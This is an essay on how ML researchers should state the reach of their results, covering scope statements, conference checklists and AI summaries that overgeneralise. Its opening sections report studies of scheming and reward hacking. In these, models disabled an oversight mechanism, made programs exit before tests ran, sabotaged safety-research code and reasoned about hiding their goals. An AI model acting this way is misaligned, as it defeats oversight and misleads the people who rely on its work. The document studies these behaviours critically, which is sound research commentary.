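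Summerfield and colleagues criticize research on scheming for relying too much on striking anecdotes, using too few control conditions, lacking a clear theory of what would count as scheming, and attributing human motives to models. They also distinguish what a model can do (capability) from what it tends to do (propensity). In one experiment, researchers gave a model a goal, such as making public transport more efficient, and told it that "nothing else matters". When the model then came across information that its developers wanted something else, it sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism. This is evidence that the model can take such a step, but weaker evidence that it tends to, because the researchers had told it to pursue the goal at all costs.

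A control would help to show whether the model is following a bad instruction too far or pursuing goals of its own. Researchers could run the same scenario without the strong instruction, or with an instruction to respect the oversight mechanism, and compare how often the behaviour occurs. If it occurs only with the strong instruction, the model is following a bad instruction too far. That is still a safety problem, but the remedy may differ from the one for a model with its own goals.

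Defenders of these experiments can reasonably reply that a single well-checked example is enough to prove a claim about capability. Rare conditions can also matter when many people use a model. Suppose a model disables oversight in 5% of runs with the experimental prompt, and one real session in 100,000 resembles those runs. With 100 million sessions a day, that would mean 50 cases a day. This calculation uses the re-weighting formula and depends on its assumptions. It would be wrong if the model recognised the experiment as a test and therefore behaved differently in real sessions. It also requires an estimate of how often such sessions occur, which a collection of alarming transcripts doesn't provide.

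Summerfield and colleagues accept that training with poorly specified rewards can produce unwanted goals, and they ask for better experiments because they think the danger should be taken seriously.

### Misalignment from production training

A November 2025 Anthropic study by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues addressed part of the problem by using coding tasks from the training of Anthropic's own production models. The researchers studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In a coding task, for example, a model can make the program exit before the tests run, so that it appears to have passed. They gave a pretrained model information about such tricks, then trained it on the coding tasks by reinforcement learning.

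At about the point when the model learned to cheat, it also started to misbehave in other ways. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. It also cooperated with fictional attackers and reasoned about hiding its goals. Standard safety training on chat conversations made it behave well in chats, but much of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent on longer tasks, so testing it only in chats would have missed the problem.

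Context made a large difference, as it did in the experiment with insecure code. When the training instructions said that exploiting the flaws was acceptable, the model still cheated almost all the time, but the broader misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. Because the two studies used different training methods and different kinds of bad behaviour, their agreement is better evidence for a shared explanation than repeating either experiment would be. In both, the model seems to generalise from what its behaviour implies about the model itself, as well as from the behaviour.

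The study is much closer to ordinary development than fine-tuning on 6,000 pieces of insecure code, because nobody trained the model directly on sabotage. But the researchers made cheating more likely than it would be in ordinary training by supplying information about the tricks and choosing tasks they knew to be vulnerable. The results show that realistic reinforcement learning can produce broad misalignment once a model learns to cheat. To estimate how often this happens in practice, a developer would have to measure how often models discover such tricks unaided, on the full mix of training tasks and with the usual safeguards in place.

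## How to state the reach of a result

MacDiarmid and colleagues found that realistic reinforcement learning can produce broad misalignment once a model learns to cheat. Without the condition "once a model learns to cheat", that sentence would cover every model trained this way, which is far more than they tested. A scope statement is a sentence or table in a paper that lists the models, tasks and conditions a result covers. Several journals and conferences now ask for one, but papers still drop conditions between the results and the title.

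### What authors have to declare

The most detailed proposal comes from psychology. *Constraints on Generality (COG)* (Simons, Shoda and Lindsay, 2017) proposes that every empirical paper name and justify the populations its findings should apply to, where "populations" covers more than groups of people. The first two columns of the table follow this proposal, and the third adapts it to neural networks.

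| What authors define | Example from psychology | Counterpart for neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | All adults, or only students at one university | Model sizes, families and seeds |
| Materials | The kind of video that participants watch | Tasks, texts and prompts |
| Procedures | Whether the interviewer needs special skill | The training recipe and the scoring method |
| Historical moment | Political attitudes just before an election | The model version and the date of the test |

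A statement of a result's reach commits its authors to a claim that others can test. If they name all adults as their population, a failure to replicate the finding in any group of adults counts against it. Authors can justify a broad claim with direct evidence or with theory, but Simons and colleagues want readers to treat a claim that rests on theory alone as "not yet supported".

One of their examples is a study of bridge players, who expected to do better in each session than they did, although they remembered their past results accurately. According to the sample statement, the same pattern should appear in other games that people regularly play against the same group, but it may depend on luck playing a part, as it does in bridge. Researchers can test that limit with a game without luck, such as chess.

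NeurIPS (2021), one of the main machine learning conferences, drew up a checklist with input from dozens of researchers. In the current version, NeurIPS asks authors whether the main claims in their abstract and introduction match the paper's scope, including how far readers can expect the results to generalise. Authors may mention larger goals as motivation if they make clear that the paper doesn't achieve them. NeurIPS also encourages a separate section on limitations, where authors should discuss, for example, whether they used only a few datasets or runs. It also asks them to state which sources of variation their error bars cover, so that readers can tell whether the bars show variation across random seeds or across test questions.

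NeurIPS rejects any paper submitted without its checklist, but answering "no" to a question on it is generally not a reason for rejection. NeurIPS also tells reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations. ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for language processing conferences, based its own checklist largely on the NeurIPS one.

The most important acceptance criterion at *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) is whether a paper's claims match its evidence. Under TMLR's *Acceptance Criteria*, authors whose claims go beyond their evidence can run more experiments or reduce the claims. Reviewers are not allowed to reject a paper because its method isn't new or doesn't set a record.

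*REFORMS* (2024), a paper in *Science Advances*, is for scientists in any field who use machine learning. *REFORMS checklist template*, by Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, lists 32 items. Authors who fill it in have to name the population their claim is about, explain why their data represent it and give any evidence of external validity. For the last item, they have to name contexts in which they do not expect the findings to hold. This item is harder to answer with a stock phrase than a general question about limitations, because they have to predict a failure.

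### Whether the rules change what authors write

There is little evidence on whether any of these rules works. A good test would compare abstracts from one conference before and after it introduced a rule, alongside abstracts from a similar conference that had none.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, counted broad conclusions in 200 abstracts from leading journals. They classed a conclusion as broad if it made an unquantified statement about a whole category, used the present tense or recommended an action. Broad conclusions appeared in 20 of the 100 medical abstracts and 88 of the 100 from general science journals. Medical journals have long had strict reporting rules for clinical trials, so the gap is consistent with the idea that such rules limit broad conclusions. But medical authors also tend to report results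 in the past tense, which this method counts as narrow, and the two groups of journals differ in many other ways.

A weakness of the checklists is that authors judge their own claims. Authors can also describe a limitation in one place and ignore it in another, as happened in the paper that compared doctoral students with "generative AI".

### How conditions drop out

Authors often drop a condition by writing a generic, which is a present-tense statement about a whole category without a word such as "some" or "most". For example, "Language models reason poorly" could refer to all language models, most of them, or only the five tested in 2024.

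Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, tested how different groups interpret scientific conclusions worded in different ways. They took 18 conclusions from psychology and medicine and wrote three versions of each, one generic ("statins reduce the risk"), one in the past tense and one with a hedge such as "might". They showed these to 192 laypeople, 240 people with graduate degrees, ChatGPT-5 and a DeepSeek model. Each survey included only one version of each conclusion, and participants rated how widely the conclusion applied and how credible it was.

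Laypeople judged the generics to be broader and more credible than most scientists did. The two AI models rated them higher still, although Peters and colleagues had predicted that laypeople would give the highest ratings. A scientist who uses a generic to make a modest claim may therefore mislead the public and the many people who use AI models to read papers. The study didn't include conclusions about neural networks, so the gap in ratings could be larger or smaller for those.

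Titles are especially prone to overstating a result's reach because they have to be short. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* makes a general claim about language models, although Kantamneni and Tegmark tested only three. "Helical number representations in three language models" would have been about as short and claimed only the part with the stronger evidence.

Leaving out a condition can even reverse a claim. SMem beat Transformers in some of Wang and Liu's runs and lost in others, depending on whether the recipe included warm-up.

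Abstracts leave out hedges as well as conditions. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), a language model interpreted the main results of papers in some fields as stronger when it read the abstracts than when it read the same papers' discussions. The study used one model and a few journals from a single publisher. The problem still matters in practice because AI tools can often access only a paper's abstract.

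Retellings of a result can leave out conditions it depends on, and small losses add up. Suppose a finding depends on four conditions, and each condition has a 90% chance of being kept in each retelling. After three retellings (an abstract, a summary and a news article), the chance that all four conditions remain is $0.9^{12}$, or about 28%.

### AI summaries that go beyond the paper

Peters and Chin-Yee counted broad conclusions in abstracts as a baseline for their main study. They then collected 4,900 summaries of scientific texts from ten language models and checked whether the conclusions were broader than those in the originals. The table shows the share of summaries with a broad conclusion for the 100 medical abstracts; 20% of the abstracts themselves had one.

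| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that also asked it to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made four of these five models write broader summaries. A more specific request to keep the original tense, numbers and sample might work better, but Peters and Chin-Yee didn't try one. For some models, they could control the temperature, which sets how random the output is. Reducing it from 0.7 to zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

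They also compared AI summaries of full medical articles with human experts' summaries of the same articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the AI summaries (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles.

Odds ratios are easy to misread as ratios of probabilities. The paper describes LLaMA 3.3's summaries as 39 times more likely than the originals to contain a broad conclusion, but 39 is an odds ratio. The share of texts with such a conclusion was 20% for the originals and 89% for the summaries, which is about four and a half times as high.

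Peters and Chin-Yee treated the original text as the standard, so they didn't judge whether a broader conclusion was justified. Some of the changes they counted, such as "reduced" becoming "reduces", may matter little to a reader. Four of the ten models, including all three versions of Claude, showed no significant difference from the original abstracts. All the models date from March 2025 or earlier. The evidence therefore supports the claim that six of ten models tested in 2024 and 2025 overgeneralised, but not the generic claim that AI summaries overgeneralise.

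### Claim tables

Some researchers now include a table of what they have and haven't shown. In *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, Shan (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, for the next or previous item among the numbers 0 to 15 or the letters a to p. For each number, Shan measured how the model's internal activity differed between "previous" and "next". Shan then added that difference to the model's activity when it was asked for the next letter, and the model shifted towards the previous letter.

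On a scale where 0 is no change and 1 is a complete switch, the shift averaged 0.55 across both directions, numbers to letters and letters to numbers. A difference taken from the wrong operations still produced a shift of about 0.29, so only part of the effect was specific to the operation. Shan had fixed a list of 36 candidates for this kind of transfer in advance, and only this one passed in both separate rounds.

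Shan's table has nine rows, most of which pair a kind of claim with wording that the evidence allows or rules out. One row excludes claims about other models, another excludes the phrase "universal language", and a third lists as untested whether the operations keep their algebraic relations, such as one undoing the other. These rows are clear and useful, but few outsiders would understand the permitted claim, a "route-bound, single-candidate replication across two intervention implementations". "Replication" may also suggest stronger evidence than there is. The second implementation repeated the test on the same model and inputs and got the same figures, which is a good check for software errors but adds no new data. A plainer version would be: "In one version of Qwen2.5-7B, with one way of wording the prompt, the internal difference between 'next' and 'previous' carried over between numbers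 and letters."

*MMLA* (Zou and Donz, 2026) describes a design for AI memory with two stores, one for temporary adjustments during a problem and one for lasting records. A table lists nine claims, with the basis for each and its status as of 13 September 2026. Two are "validated in scope". One of these is that the system handles records correctly, which it did for all 300 test records with each of three seeds. The claim that matters most to a potential user, that the complete system works better than the alternatives, is "untested".

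A reader can learn this from half a page, which is valuable in a report of more than 200 pages. But the report uses four labels where two would be enough. "Unqualified" and "not met" both mark claims that failed a test, while "unvalidated" and "untested" both mark claims that nobody has properly tested.

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, uses different terms to mark how far a result reaches. Researchers often report that a language model's activity can predict brain recordings of people listening to speech. Jia calls any reproducible statistical link of this kind "correspondence" and reserves "alignment" for a match that passes four tests. First, the model's predictions must beat strict controls. Second, its pattern of matches across brain regions must resemble the pattern between brains. Third, removing a mechanism from the model must harm the corresponding predictions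 in particular. Fourth, the match must approach the level of agreement between brain recordings.

None of Jia's 146 combined results passed. If beating a simple baseline had been enough, 196 of the 414 prediction results would have counted as successes. Such a strict rule makes positive claims trustworthy, but it also makes negative claims harder to interpret. In one of the three main datasets, even profiles from different people's brains didn't match well enough to pass the second test, so a language model's failure there is weak evidence against alignment.

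One advantage of reserved words over a table is that they stay in a sentence when somebody quotes it. A table is worth the space when a project makes many claims that are easy to confuse. It should probably have no more than about five rows, in words that the abstract could also use. For a paper with one main result, a good sentence works as well as a table.

### Five sentences about one result

Larson's memory network makes a good test case because the paper reports the network's failures as well as its success. The sentences in the table run from too weak to too strong.

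| Sentence | Reach | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| "Fast-weight networks may be able to recall some associations." | Much too weak | One successful run, which earlier researchers already had |
| "A small fast-weight network recalled 32 new pairings almost perfectly." | A little too weak | One successful run on this task |
| "A 14-million-parameter fast-weight network trained on invented episodes learned to recall 32 new pairings, choosing the right answer out of 32 for 99.95% of questions on average over three seeds." | About right | Larson's three runs and 4,096 test questions |
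| "Matrix memories recall facts better than vector memories or Transformers." | Too strong | A vector network with equal memory and a comparable write rule, a Transformer that learns the task, separate tuning for each design, and several tasks |
| "Language models can replace their growing cache with a fixed-size memory and recall just as well." | Far too strong | Matched comparisons in large pretrained models on ordinary text with many competing facts |

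The first sentence would be true whatever Larson had found, so a reader can't use it. The third is the longest, but it contains no "may" or "might". It also makes clear that the network had to choose among only 32 tokens, not from its whole vocabulary.

Three successes out of three don't justify changing the third sentence to "this recipe reliably learns to recall 32 pairings". By the formula for trials without a failure, the recipe could still fail with up to 63% of seeds. Larson would need 29 successes in a row to be 95% confident that it works with at least 90% of seeds.

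The fourth sentence generalizes from a difference between three trained networks to a rule about three designs. This is especially risky here because nobody knows why the Transformer failed.

Existing evidence counts against the fifth sentence. In Allen-Zhu's largest runs, models with a fixed-size memory were much worse than Transformers at finding a stated birth year. The sentence can't be true for texts of unlimited length, because a fixed-size memory eventually runs out of room.

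### A short template

A scope statement for a small controlled study can usually fit into one paragraph:

> We tested [system: design, size and training recipe] on [domain] in [date]. It scored [result and interval] in [test cells], with [number] seeds per cell. [Comparison] scored [result] and also differed in [known differences]. We have not tested [next step], where we expect [outcome].

For Larson's study, it might read:

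> In 2026, we trained a fast-weight network with 14 million parameters and a 32 KiB matrix memory on invented pairings. Given 32 pairings in contexts padded with repeated filler to as many as 1,798 tokens, it chose the right answer out of 32 at least 99.8% of the time with each of three seeds. A vector network stayed at chance, but its memory was 1/64 the size and it wrote to memory by a different rule. A Transformer also stayed at chance, and we don't know why. We have not tested recall when new pairings replace the filler, but we expect it to fall.

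The prediction at the end is invented, since Larson doesn't make one, but the template includes it to give other researchers something to refute. The next step should be a test that could change how people use the result. Here, that test would use competing facts rather than a longer stretch of filler. The date and exact model identifier are essential for a commercial model, but the date matters little for a network that anyone can retrain from a published recipe.

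### Objections to scope statements

Lists of limits often protect authors without informing readers. "Our results may not generalise to larger models" fits every small study, so it can't help anyone judge a particular one. Larson says that explaining the gap would take a vector network with equal memory. That remark is specific to the experiment, so the next researcher knows what to run. SPSP's *Guidelines and examples for writing an effective constraints on generality section*, from a society of social psychologists, advises authors to give their reasons for expecting a finding to vary. For a small network, that could mean predicting that a gain will shrink with size and explaining why.

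Simons and colleagues recommend closing with a boilerplate sentence, which says that the authors have no reason to think the results depend on anything they haven't listed. This is somewhat useful because it makes a claim that others can refute. But few people who train neural networks could honestly write it, because they know that results often depend on the learning rate, the warm-up and other settings they held fixed. They should name the settings they suspect matter.

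Other critics worry that too much caution obscures useful results. Much of this problem comes from confusing hedges with scope. "May" and "suggests" lower the confidence of a claim without specifying where it holds, while a precise scope lets the author drop the hedge and write "recalled". A paper can still devote too many words to what it didn't show. Three of the eight sentences in Larson's abstract concern failures. The abstract has to mention the failed Transformer, because readers would otherwise assume that the matrix network had outperformed a working one. Larson could have left the test with 48 pairings for the main text, since one short run per design establishes very little.

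Wording can also be too narrow for the evidence. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad statements are essential to science when the evidence supports them. Researchers have found induction heads in several families of language models, so writing only that "two models contained induction heads" would leave out most of what people know.

Small laboratories object to the cost of experiments on large models. At Allen-Zhu's price of roughly $100,000 a run, five matched pairs of 8-billion-parameter models would cost $1 million, about 5,000 times as much as training Cadmus. A reviewer who routinely asks for such runs shuts out most universities. The request is fair only if the paper makes a claim about large models, and even then the authors can narrow the claim instead of paying for the runs, as TMLR allows.

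Narrowing a claim can still make a paper harder to publish. Simons and colleagues concede that reviewers may find a heavily restricted result less interesting, which is one reason they want every paper in a journal to include a statement of its result's reach. NeurIPS (2026) has a category for ideas too large to validate in a single paper, but it requires them to be highly original and significant, so most careful small studies won't qualify. Under TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies*, by contrast, a paper that meets the criteria should be accepted even if its contribution is modest. A small laboratory can also specify the large run that would test its idea and the effect size it expects, so that a group with more computing power can carry it out.
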